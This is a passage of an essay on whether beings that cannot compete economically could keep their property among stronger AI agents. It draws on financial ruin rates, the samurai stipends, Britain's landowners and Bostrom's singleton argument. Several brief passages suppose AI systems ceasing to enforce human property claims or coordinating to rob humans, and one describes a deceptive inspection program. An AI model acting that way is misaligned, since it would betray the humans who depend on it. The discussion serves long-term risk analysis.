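Good law and distance from enemies may each explain some of this stability. Białkowski and Ronn point out that the United States has not faced a serious risk of invasion since 1814, and they found that British and Swedish share prices recovered as the danger of a German invasion passed. If Britain's survival in 1940 depended partly on the Channel, its long record of paying interest is weaker evidence for the power of institutions than it seems. A non-competitive being living among stronger agents would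 also lack the protection of distance.

### The odds over 100 and 1,000 years

Shareholders lost everything in two of the 23 stock markets with records back to 1900, those of Russia and China. The 23 markets were open for about 2,700 years in total, so the chance of total loss was roughly 0.07 percent a year.

Savers who held bonds and deposits fared worse. By a rough count, they were ruined nine times in the same 23 countries: twice each in Germany and Russia, and once each in Austria, China, France, Italy and Japan. Eight of the nine cases happened between 1914 and 1950. The ninth was in Russia in 1992, when prices rose about 26-fold and destroyed the deposits people had built up under communism. Nine cases in about 2,900 country-years is a chance of 0.3 percent a year, but between 1914 and 1950 the chance was about 1 percent a year.

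The earlier survival formula, (1 − *λ*)^*t*, turns a constant yearly chance *λ* into the odds of lasting *t* years.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Basis | Intact after 100 years | Intact after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | Shares, since 1900 | 93% | 50% |
| 0.3% | Bonds and deposits, since 1900 | 74% | 5% |
| 1% | Bonds and deposits, 1914–1950 | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 3% | Ten times the 0.3% rate | 5% | Less than 1 in a trillion |

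These rates probably understate the risk to an individual. They leave out fraud, bad investments and seizures aimed at one group, such as the Nazi confiscations. They also leave out countries without continuous records from 1900, among them Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Cuba, where communist governments took over private firms. The rates may overstate the risk in a rich, stable country today, since eight of the nine cases of ruin came from one unusually bad period.

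No historical record is long enough to show that a digital mind would probably keep its property for thousands of years. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping it for 1,000 years, the mind would need a yearly chance of ruin of about 0.01 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 independent country-years without a ruin. The record since 1900 covers about 3,000 country-years and includes nine ruins.

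### Spreading the risk

Owning assets in many countries turns the chance of losing everything into something more like a yearly fee. If a retiree spreads her money evenly over many countries and rebalances every year, a ruin somewhere costs her only that country's portion. On average, she loses a fraction *λ* of her wealth each year, so the holding she needs to live on for ever rises from *P*/(*r* − *p*) to about

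*W* = *P*/(*r* − *p* − *λ*),

where *P*, *r* and *p* are, as before, her yearly costs, her return and the rate at which her costs rise. If her return is 5 percent, and her necessities cost 30,000 a year and do not get dearer, a yearly risk of 0.3 percent raises the sum she needs from 600,000 to about 638,000. That is a cheap way to avoid a one in four chance of losing everything within a century.

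The calculation assumes that ruins are independent and that she can still collect what she owns abroad, but history casts doubt on both. The ruins of the last century came in clusters because the same wars caused many of them. Taylor explains in *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* that money moved freely between markets before 1914, and that when war broke out, officials feared billions of dollars would flow home between the Allies and Germany. Exchanges were closing just as investors were trying to get their foreign money back. During both world wars, governments also seized enemy citizens' property. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the index company MSCI removed Russian shares from its main indexes at a price of practically zero, and many foreign funds could not sell theirs.

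Mixing assets also helps. In the 2026 yearbook, Dimson and colleagues report that shares and bonds have each lost more than 70 percent of their real value several times, while a mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds has never lost more than half. This can be true only of markets that survived, since a Russian with the same mix lost all of it in 1917 and 1918.

### If change speeds up

Rates of ruin per year may be the wrong measure if the economy starts to change much faster. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year over the past century, doubling about every 23 years. Savers in bonds and deposits faced a 0.3 percent chance of ruin per year, or about 7 percent per doubling. If automation raised growth to 30 percent a year, the economy would double every 2.6 years. With the same risk per doubling, the yearly chance of ruin would be about 2.6 percent, and the chance of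 getting through a 30-year retirement without ruin would fall from 91 percent to 45 percent.

Whether risk follows growth in this way depends on what causes the ruins. Wars, revolutions and bankrupt governments caused the nine in the record, and these do not obviously happen more often when incomes rise quickly. Growth can even prevent them, since a government whose tax revenue doubles every few years has less need to inflate away its debts. But fast growth did not save Russia, whose industry was among the fastest growing in Europe before 1914. Rapid shifts in power among groups and countries could start conflicts that steady growth would not, and an AI economy would probably bring both fast growth and such shifts.

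The decline of whole industries is less dangerous to shareholders than it looks. About 80 percent of the value of American listed firms in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, according to the 2026 yearbook. Railways shrank from 63 percent of the American market to less than 1 percent. Yet railway shares returned more than the market as a whole, because investors had paid modest prices for them and kept collecting the profits. Shareholders can live well on a declining industry as long as its managers pay out its profits.

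A retiree who spreads her wealth across countries could be better off in a faster and more dangerous economy. If returns rise to 20 percent and the chance of ruin to 3 percent a year, she needs about 176,000, compared with 638,000 at today's rates. Someone with everything in one country also gains from the higher return but has only a 40 percent chance of keeping her property for 30 years. If a single event threatens property everywhere, such as AI systems ceasing to enforce human claims, owning assets in 20 countries is no safer than owning them in one.

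## Classes that lived on inherited income

Most people who lost their savings to war or inflation in the last century could still work, or had children who could. Whole classes have also lived for generations on income they received by birth or membership, and until that income stopped, their position was closer to that of a non-competitive being.

### The samurai and their stipends

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, made up five or six percent of a population of about thirty million, according to Sakeda and Akita in *The Samurai Disestablished*. Their ancestors had held land, but by the eighteenth century most samurai lived in their lord's castle town on a yearly rice stipend that passed from father to son. The rice kept its value when food prices rose, but a samurai owned only his lord's promise to pay it.

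In 1868 samurai from the south-west overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name, and in 1871 their government abolished the lords' domains. The central treasury then had to pay every stipend, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend( 25Yen)*. The stipends took as much as half of state revenue, according to SamuraiWiki, though other estimates are nearer a third. One cabinet could now stop payments that some 270 lords had each made to their own men. It also had less reason to continue them after 1873, when it introduced conscription and no longer needed a warrior class to fight.

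The Meiji government cut samurai stipends in steps. Samurai whose lords had fought on the losing side of the civil war of 1868–69 soon had barely enough to live on. Abei Iwane, from one of those domains, received 16 koku of rice where his father had received 65. (A koku is about 180 litres, roughly what one adult ate in a year.) In 1873 the government began to tax stipends. That December it offered to buy out stipends of less than 100 koku for six years' worth of payments, half in cash and half in bonds that paid 8 percent, and 94,656 people accepted over the next three years. In 1876 it made everyone else exchange their stipends for bonds.

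| Yearly stipend | People | Bonds received, in years of stipend | Interest rate | New income as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | about 500 | 5 to 7.5 | 5% | 25 to 38% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | about 15,000 | 7.75 to 11 | 6% | 47 to 66% |
| Under 100 yen | about 262,000 | 11.5 to 14 | 7% | 81 to 98% |

The people with the smallest stipends kept most of their cash income, but it was very little. Their bonds were worth 415 yen on average and paid 29 yen a year, or about 8 sen a day, when a labourer in Tokyo earned about three times as much. The payments were also now fixed in money. In 1877 samurai in the south-west rebelled, but their training in war did not save the stipends, because an army of conscripts defeated them. The government paid for the war partly by printing notes, which reduced the value of every other samurai's bonds. By 1880 the price of rice had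 roughly doubled, so 29 yen bought about half as much.

Prices fell again in the early 1880s, and people who still had their bonds recovered most of that loss. Many had sold them by then, to buy food or to start businesses that failed. An inspector who visited Ishikawa prefecture in 1882 reported that most former samurai there did no work and increasingly faced hunger and cold. He blamed laziness, though the law had barred them from farming or trade until ten years earlier.

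The former lords did much better, even though the exchange cost them a larger fraction of their income. In 1877 they pooled their bonds to found a bank, which invested in railways. The bank served them well for half a century, until it closed in the financial crisis of 1927.

Some samurai thought the stipends could not be justified. In 1874 Abei wrote to his governor, demanding that officials let him give up his stipend, as the law allowed. He argued that anyone who took unearned income for a day "deprives someone in his country of a day's labor". Only 10 to 20 percent of the samurai in his area were willing to do the same, and the governor, perhaps out of kindness, tried to talk them out of it. Abei had worked as an official and farmed silkworms, and he later became vice-president of the lower house of parliament.

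### Britain's landowners

Millidge bases his forecast of a shrinking human share on what happened to Europe's landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries they were at best minor players, and in several countries this happened without violence.

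Britain is the best-documented peaceful case. In the 1870s about 7,000 families owned roughly four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Then railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, and by 1894 the price of wheat had fallen by more than half. Farm rents in England fell by about a quarter on average, and by much more in the wheat-growing east. Other prices were falling too, so a landlord without debts could still buy nearly as much as before.

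Many landlords had debts. Suppose a landlord collected 10,000 pounds a year in rent and owed 5,000 of it in mortgage interest and allowances to his mother and sisters. When rents fell by a quarter, he had 2,500 pounds left instead of 5,000.

The *strict settlement*, the legal device that had kept these estates together, made their losses worse. Each heir received the income for life but could not sell the land. This stopped spendthrifts from ruining the family, as Trammell and Patel hope trusts will do in an automated economy, but it also kept the family's wealth in farmland while farmland was losing value. In 1882 Parliament let these heirs sell if the proceeds stayed in trust. A trust meant to last for centuries would need the same freedom to change what it owns.

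The top rate of estate duty, a tax on inheritance, then rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. If an estate is inherited every 30 years, these rates cost it about 0.3, 1.7 and 5.2 percent a year. Farmland seldom earned its owner more than 3 or 4 percent a year, so a family that paid the 80 percent rate in full could not keep its estate on rents alone. Families reduced the tax by giving land to their heirs early or by moving it into companies and trusts.

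After the First World War, many landowners sold land. One well-known estimate is that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, although some later historians think this is far too high. In England and Wales, the share of farmland owned by the people who farmed it rose from about 11 percent in 1914 to about 36 percent in 1927. Land prices fell in the 1920s, so a family that had sold in 1919 and bought government bonds did better than its former tenants, who had borrowed to buy their farms at the top of the market.

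The families that stayed richest mostly owned something besides farmland. The Grosvenors, dukes of Westminster, owned the land that Mayfair and Belgravia were built on. Others had coal under their estates. Some married American heiresses, and by 1896 about a quarter of British peers were company directors, often because a title on the board reassured investors.

Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames through English probate records from 1858 to 2012. They found that wealth, measured on a logarithmic scale, persisted from one generation to the next at a rate of 0.70 to 0.75. At a rate of 0.72, families that start with 100 times the typical fortune have, on average, about 2.4 times the typical fortune five generations later, which leaves them comfortable but unable to live on their inheritance.

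Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about what the aristocrats' decline meant. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the few whose titles people still recognise. Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, out of 170 to 190 million people, and hardly any of their descendants live on rents. (Many of those nobles were never rich, however, especially in Poland and Spain, where the title was common.)

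A third reader objected to treating the aristocracy as a single body with an interest in staying dominant. Many individual aristocrats gained from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. The reader thinks humans could adapt to AI in a similar way, perhaps by moving their minds onto computers and joining the AIs. This is a fair reply if the question is how individual aristocrats lived. Landowners who sold at a good price and bought railway shares were richer than their grandfathers, and might not have cared that their class no longer governed the country.

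These classes adapted in different ways, though, and some would be closed to a non-competitive being. It could sell its land and buy shares, but it could not count on marrying into a richer family or getting a seat on a company's board, because both depend on somebody wanting something it offers besides money.

Another reply is that the comparison may not hold. Britain's landowners had no such advantage, but if engineers learn to make AI systems fully loyal, humans would enter the new economy as if the aristocrats had owned a matching share of loyal industrialists and workers as well as the land. Humans would then have no cleverer rivals among their own employees.

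### How families recovered after losing their wealth

Some elites lost nearly everything at once, and their descendants still ended up ahead. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) compares the grandchildren of China's landlords and rich peasants with the grandchildren of everyone else. Around 1950, the Communist government took the landlords' land, and mobs and officials killed hundreds of thousands of them, perhaps more than a million. During the Cultural Revolution, the government largely shut their children out of higher education. The two groups became nearly equal for a generation, but the old elite's grandchildren now earn about 16 percent more than others and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. The paper attributes this to knowledge and attitudes that parents taught at home, and to family networks that survived the revolutions.

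An older Chinese case is similar. Shiue and Keller (2025) found in *People versus Places* that elite families kept their position after the Ming dynasty collapsed in the seventeenth century, while the regions that saw the most destruction stayed worse off. Families more exposed to the destruction turned towards careers that depended on the civil service examinations, and passed that ambition on to their descendants. A family's knowledge of how to pass the exams could survive the loss of its property.

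In 1860, enslaved people accounted for about half of all wealth in the American South, and 21 percent of white households there owned them. Emancipation ended this ownership, and the owners received no compensation except in Washington, D.C. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 percent at the median and 75 percent at the 90th percentile.

In the working paper *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) used census records to follow about 200,000 heads of household to 1870 and 350,000 sons to 1900. They compared families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Men who had owned 18 or more slaves had about 20 percent less wealth in 1870 than equally rich men who had owned one. By 1900 their sons had caught up, and the authors report that the grandsons later overtook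 their peers in schooling and jobs. In the published version (2021), they conclude more cautiously that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and that the grandsons had fully converged by 1940.

The comparison is with other white Southerners, and the whole region had become poorer, so these findings do not mean that the families got their old fortunes back. When Ager and colleagues compared rich Southerners with equally rich Northerners instead, about a quarter of the fathers' loss remained in 1900 and a tenth in 1940. The 1900 census also did not ask about wealth, so they estimated each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. A son who became a merchant counts as having a typical merchant's fortune.

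The researchers doubt that inherited business skill explains the recovery, since it was just as strong in cities, where the comparison families included merchants and manufacturers. Contacts seem more important. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less than their own. In North Carolina, more than 60 percent of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent farming and planter families. Edward Copelan, whose family in Georgia had lost most of its wealth, left farming to become a clerk and later a successful merchant. The American Economic Association, which published the research, also mentions political connections. Former slaveholders lobbied for laws that made it harder for freed people to leave one employer for another, and most had kept their land.

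In all these cases, somebody was willing to hire the family's sons, marry them or lend them money. Suppose two people each have a fortune of 600,000, lose nine tenths of it, and need 30,000 a year to live. One can earn her living and save 3,000 a year. At a 5 percent return, her savings add about 200,000 to her remaining 60,000 over 30 years, not counting returns on the 60,000. The other cannot earn anything, so her 60,000 runs out after two years. A non-competitive being could not earn its living either, so a loss that set the planters back a generation would kill it.

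Education would not help her, because machines would already know whatever she learned. Contacts would help only if they still had something to share. The Southern marriages worked as a kind of insurance, in which families that had lost less supported those that had lost more, and this fails when everyone in the network loses at the same time. The record also leaves out the families that did worst. Surveys of grandchildren miss landlords whom mobs killed before they had children, and the Southern data include only men who survived the war.

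Recovery can fail even for people who can work. Ager and colleagues cite research finding that in the Cape Colony, now part of South Africa, the sons of slaveholders who had received less compensation died younger.

Slaveholders lost a claim over other people that they never had any right to. The same could happen to humans who live on the work of AI systems they own. If a legislature decided those systems were persons, the humans would lose their claims without any theft, and many people might think the former owners deserved no compensation.

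### Who escaped

Beings that cannot recover from a loss have to avoid it, and a few groups of idle owners have done so. England's monasteries failed to, although in 1535 their net income of about 136,000 pounds a year exceeded the king's ordinary revenue. Henry VIII began closing the smaller ones in 1536, and by 1540 all of them, some 800 houses, were gone. Monks who cooperated received pensions for life, typically five or six pounds a year, which was somewhat more than a labourer earned. Nuns often received only two or three pounds, and the law kept them from marrying until 1549. The pensions did not rise with prices, which had gone up by about two thirds by 1560.

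Henry VIII had sold or given away more than half of the land he seized from the monasteries by the time he died in 1547. When his daughter Mary restored the Catholic Church seven years later, Parliament insisted that the buyers keep what they had bought, and the Pope's envoy agreed. A restored government or a court that changes its mind may be able to punish a seizure, but it will struggle to undo one after influential people have bought the property.

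The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge also lived on rents from land that dead benefactors had given them. A law of 1545 gave Henry VIII the power to take that land, but he left the colleges alone. They trained the clergy and many of the officials his government relied on, and Cambridge appealed to its friends at court, including the queen, Catherine Parr. In 1546 Henry founded Trinity College, Cambridge, partly with land from the monasteries, and it is now the richest college in either university. Oxford's colleges for monks had already closed with the monasteries.

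A law of 1576 also protected the colleges against inflation. It made them collect at least a third of the rent on new leases in grain or its current price, with that share converted to wheat at 6 shillings and 8 pence a quarter (about 290 litres). If the rent was 30 pounds, 10 pounds of it became 30 quarters of wheat. When wheat later reached 40 shillings a quarter, those 30 quarters were worth 60 pounds, and the total rent was 80 pounds. The samurai had lost this kind of protection when they exchanged their income in rice for money.

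Belonging to a useful institution can protect idle people. Until Victorian reforms, many college fellows drew an income for life, so long as they did not marry, and had few or no duties. Edward Gibbon, who studied at Oxford in 1752, remembered the fellows of his college as "decent easy men" who enjoyed the founder's gifts. Nobody took their income for two and a half centuries after Henry VIII's death, because people valued the colleges for other reasons. This protection failed in France, where the revolutionary government closed the universities in 1793 and ordered the sale of their endowments.

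Political strength protected other owners. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it gave the slaveholders 20 million pounds, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending. Plantation owners sat in both houses and had lobbied hard. The freed people, who had no votes, received nothing. American slaveholders had even more political power, but they went to war and lost. Compensating them would have cost 2.7 billion dollars, more than half of the country's yearly output.

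Kinship seems to have softened the terms of a loss more often than it prevented one. Japan's new rulers were samurai who abolished their own class's income but gave the holders bonds, whereas China's landlords received nothing. Monks and nuns had brothers and cousins among the gentry who bought their land, which may be partly why they received pensions. Some of the Osage's white relatives by marriage murdered them for their oil income. The ems in Hanson's scenario would begin as copies of particular people, so at first many would have living human relatives, but AI systems that weren't copied from a person would have none.

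## Whether protection requires one highest authority

Bostrom thinks that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, can protect beings who cannot compete. If they depend on the restraint of the strong, he thinks they will lose out in the long run. Henry VIII, for example, left the Oxford and Cambridge colleges alone because he found them useful, and no higher power could have stopped him if he had changed his mind.

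### Three doubts about leaving it to the market

The obvious alternative to a singleton is to let people who value leisure, art and friendship pay for them. Few people today think the state must tax investment to get its citizens to enjoy themselves. Bostrom asks why eudaemonic agents, which keep such pursuits even though they reduce efficiency, could not also decide for themselves how much to spend on enjoyment and how much to invest. He gives three reasons to doubt that this would work.

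Courts may not enforce property rights perfectly, so stronger agents may rob weaker ones, bend the law in their favour, or do both, as the Osage guardians did.

Owners' values may also change. A eudaemonic population lasts only if its members never die or change their preferences, if they pass those preferences on undiluted, or if as many agents take up the eudaemonic life as abandon it. If 1 percent of each generation turned to pure growth and nobody turned back, only 37 percent would remain after 100 generations. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind could copy itself before an upgrade and let the copy undo any change it disliked, a safeguard that biological humans lack.

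Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life may be a *public good*, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they paid. Suppose a million people would each give $100 to ensure that such life still exists in the far future, and ensuring it through a fund costs $20 million. They would all be better off if each paid $20. But if one person's $20 raises the fund's chance of success by only a millionth, that contribution is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so she keeps her money. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the fund never starts.

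The public-good problem matters less to a retiree who only wants to survive, because she gets the whole benefit of the food she buys. Of the three doubts, only imperfect enforcement threatens a being that has enough property and wants to keep its way of life.

### What it costs to hold a share steady

Bostrom argues against trying to prevent fitness-maximizers from ever arising. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure, and blocking every such change would mean banning most experiments. Banning the most efficient ways of working would also be expensive. He prefers to tax fitness-maximizers and subsidise eudaemonic minds, at rates that keep the latter thriving.

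The subsidy could be cheap. Suppose non-competitive beings own 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the total. Without help, their share shrinks by 5 percent a year. To hold it steady, everyone else must give them 5 percent of their own holdings each year:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percent of total wealth. If the world's wealth is five times its yearly income, that is a quarter of one percent of income. Rich countries gave about a third of one percent of theirs in foreign aid in 2024.

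Besides keeping its recipients alive, this transfer would let them keep up with land rents that rose as fast as the whole economy, which an investor with a shrinking share could not do. If the recipients multiplied, the transfer would have to grow for each to keep the same share.

The hard part is making everyone pay for the transfer. Suppose all these beings live in one country that owns 10 percent of the world's wealth, including their 1 percent, and that this country pays the whole cost. Its other owners lose about 0.56 percent of their wealth in the first year. As they fall behind the rest of the world, the cost takes a larger part of what they have left, and after about 190 years they have nothing.

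Rich owners would probably leave long before then. If moving abroad costs 1 percent of a fortune once, avoiding a tax of 0.56 percent a year would recover that cost in less than two years. At the worldwide rate of 0.05 percent, it would take 20 years, and there would be nowhere untaxed to go.

Bostrom argues that local protectors have the same weakness. A country or colony can favour eudaemonic agents inside its borders, but rivals that put all their effort into growth will outperform it. It must then give up its policy or become marginal, and a government that sees this coming may cut its support early. A singleton has no rivals, so it can grow more slowly than it might without being overtaken.

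The argument is strongest when the burden is large, growth is fast, or the period is long. A country that spent 0.05 percent of its wealth a year on its dependants would take almost 1,400 years to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical rival. That is long enough for a human retiree, but not for a digital mind that intends to live for 10,000 years.

### Alliances that nobody can leave

Bostrom considers how eudaemonic agents might survive a general war over resources. They could join alliances that included fitness-maximizers, so the war need not set one kind of agent against the other. Human alliances break up, but advanced minds might be able to prove that they had bound themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives. Competing alliances would want recruits, and some eudaemonic agents could offer their support in exchange for a guarantee of safety.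 If their side won, its members would be permanently bound to keep the promise.

This protects only those who have something to offer when the alliances are bidding. A retiree with land or savings might qualify if she could commit them early, while a being with neither would have to hope for charity. Many agents could also die on the losing side. The winning alliance, with no rivals left and basic laws that bind all its members, would be a kind of singleton. Bostrom concludes that it would be safer to create a singleton without the war.

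### Coordination without a world government

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi shares Bostrom's fear of undirected competition. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they won the fights over land. Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

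If an evolutionary future is certain when world government, strong coordination and defensive advantage are all missing, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 70 percent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60 percent, and the chance of no defensive advantage if both are absent at 60 percent, which gives about 25 percent. Assadi proposes no numbers, but argues that only very confident people can dismiss the risk. This takes less confidence than it sounds, since anyone who gives each remedy an 80 percent chance when the earlier ones fail gets a risk below 1 percent. An evolutionary future also need not ruin every small owner, and a retiree might keep her flat.

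People can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers policed the system themselves, since anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was. Governments also coordinated without a ruler when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

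Alanya's system would not suit a wealthy enclave of idle owners. Each fisher in Alanya guards his own turn and is about as strong as the person he might have to confront. An enclave cannot stand up to a far stronger neighbour, so it needs other strong powers to protect it, and those powers can agree to end that protection. Austria, Prussia and Russia jointly guaranteed the independence of the free city of Kraków in 1815. In 1846, after an uprising there, the three agreed that Austria could annex it. Britain and France protested but did not prevent the annexation.

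Bargains also fail when the stronger party cannot commit to keeping them. In one of Assadi's examples, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and might divide the disputed resources accordingly. But the larger share makes the favoured country stronger, and it may then demand more. An enclave that gave up a tenth of its remaining land at each threat to keep the peace would have about a third left after ten threats.

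Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries in environmental treaties deposit money they would lose by breaking the agreement. Suppose ten equal powers own 99 percent of the world's wealth and an enclave owns 1 percent. The enclave's wealth is about a tenth of one power's, so each power would have to deposit more than a tenth of its wealth to make seizing the whole enclave unprofitable. If the enclave had 0.01 percent of all wealth, a deposit of about a thousandth of each power's wealth would be enough. If a power that robbed the enclave lost its deposit to the other powers, they would have a reason to expose the robbery. But deposits would not have saved Kraków, because its guarantors could have returned one another's deposits.

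The jointly built enforcer that Bostrom and Shulman proposed could serve here too, but one side might hide a flaw in it. Assadi gives the example of a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to write software for inspecting warheads under a nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to look correct while giving false results, and the winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

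Assadi is unsure whether future technology will favour honesty or deception. Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, but he replies that if these AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may find the code as hard to interpret as we find our own brains. Good coordination among AIs would not necessarily help humans, since it would also make it easier for the AIs to agree to rob them.

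### Defences that hold against anyone

If defenders have a large enough advantage, an enclave can ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The sea no longer protects the people of North Sentinel Island, who still live by hunting and gathering, but the Indian government does by forbidding anyone to approach. India is not a singleton, and the islanders have nothing to offer it in return, though they also have little that anyone wants to take.

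A weak country can deter an attack by threatening serious harm in return. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A wealthy enclave could buy such weapons, but it would need someone to build and control them. If an AI did this, the enclave would be vulnerable to a powerful guard instead of a powerful neighbour. The enclave would also have to keep its weapons up to date while its share of the world's wealth fell.

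An owner might also threaten to destroy what it has. Sandberg (2018) assumes in *Space races* that settled territory is safe for this reason. A civilisation that can turn matter into energy can burn its resources before an invader gets them, so the invader would use up its own resources and gain nothing. The threat only deters an attacker who wants the resources, and an enclave that carries it out dies. Biological humans would struggle to convince a much faster attacker that they would act in time.

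Eudaemonic groups could also compete hard at first and start living as they please once nobody can reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will permanently separate groups of galaxies. Assadi mentions this as a possible source of lasting safety, but groups relying on it would have to put off enjoyment until then, so it would not help anyone who wants to retire at an ordinary age.

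### The race for unclaimed stars

Even secure owners hold only what somebody has already claimed. In the model of Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists send ships, or "seeds", to distant stars, and whoever lands first owns the star. A colony uses its star to build more seeds. If the colony has built up resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and it must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the journey, then it can expect to found

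*R*/(*C* × *A*)

new colonies, as long as the stars it aims for are still free.

Suppose a colony has 10,000 units of resources, each seed takes 10 units, and one seed in 500 survives. The colony can launch 1,000 seeds and found two colonies. A rival could launch earlier, with only 5,000 units, found one colony and get ahead. Others would copy the rival or fall behind, so the frontier moves faster until each colony on it founds just one more on average. A frontier colony that devotes anything to art or rest will probably have no successor. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

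The picture assumes that colonists differ in their aims, each colony chooses for itself, the process runs for a long time, and nobody enforces claims to empty stars. Hanson says his model leaves out property rights and coordination among colonies. In a 2008 article, he adds that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era".

A race can be wasteful even between two patient owners. Let each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. If they spend *a* and *b*, the first ends with

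(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

When each spends a quarter of a galaxy, neither can do better by spending a different amount. They still split the prize equally, and each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed on the split beforehand, each would have had a whole galaxy.

An owner with few resources may get nothing. Sandberg considers two groups that race from the same place, each putting a fraction *f* of its resources into the mass of its probes and the rest into accelerating them. With perfect engines, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. A group that uses half its resources for probe mass reaches 87 percent of light speed. A group twice as rich can build the same probes with a quarter of its resources and reach 97 percent. Over a billion light-years, its probes arrive about 120 million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of the universe, and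 it can arrive first at every target.

The poorer group could try to overcome its disadvantage by sending fewer, faster probes to a few good places, though the richer group could do the same if it found out. Dust, radiation and the fuel needed for braking also limit useful speed, and near that limit extra wealth helps little. Sandberg concludes that secrecy and chance would then matter a great deal.

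Some writers think eudaemonic agents would lose very little by joining the race to colonize space. They could send probes almost as fast as anyone else's, carrying instructions to build pleasant societies after the race is over. If those instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The plan works only for agents rich and patient enough to race, and only if the machines still follow the instructions at the end.

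### Who could enforce a claim in space

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, but it has no rule for dividing the stars among settlers. Some property rule would therefore have to replace "first come, first served", and somebody would have to punish those who ignored it.

Hanson doubted this was practical in a March 1998 email thread titled *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He argued that any effective property rule would slow colonisation. "Sooners", named after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before its official opening, would then get ahead of law-abiding colonists, and the cost of catching them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that large regions might consist of colonists with a common ancestry who would respect one another's claims. Races would then break out only at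 the borders, and the interiors would stay mostly untouched. Hanson replied that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, and that settling the question would take a model.

Bostrom would avoid the chase by building obedience into the colonists. Every probe sent out would have a basic desire to follow the singleton's fundamental laws, including one requiring the probe's descendants to share that desire. Checks on each new generation would become stricter as technology improved. A singleton could also wait to settle space until it could do so safely.

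The checks would have to improve faster than the colonies multiplied. Suppose the first colony has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a defector, and the number of colonies doubles every generation. If the chance per colony halves each time, the total risk stays at one in 1,000 per generation, and a defector will probably appear within 700 generations. If the chance per colony falls to a quarter each time, the total risk over all generations stays below 0.2 percent.

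A retiree can survive without distant galaxies, so losing the race for them harms her only if the winners return with enough wealth or weapons to threaten her, or if she cares what happens to the rest of the universe. Bostrom also counts the loss of the rest of the universe, so he asks more of a protector than she needs to stay alive.

### Is one law for everyone already a singleton?

Hanson gives a bleak account of places beyond the law, but he also expects law to protect humans among far stronger machines. These views are compatible because the machines in his hopeful scenario live close together and depend on the same courts. If all of them enforced one property law on one another, they might already have created the singleton that Bostrom recommends.

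The table applies the powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Stops a strong robber anywhere | Taxes everyone | Divides unclaimed territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states with their own courts | No | No | No |
| A treaty among states to respect property | While its members keep it | No | If the treaty covers it |
| One property law that all strong agents enforce | Yes | Only if the law includes a tax | If the law covers it |
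| A singleton | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A law that all strong agents enforce comes close to being a singleton, since Bostrom counts even a shared moral code as one if it prescribes enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour towards some goal. A law that only forbids theft does not meet that standard, because it leaves everyone to pursue their own goals and cannot hold anyone's share steady.

Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Congress could make treaties and declare war, but it could not tax, so it asked the states for money and often did not get it. A world confederation of this kind might punish an open robbery and still fail to collect the 0.05 percent that would keep non-competitive beings from falling behind.

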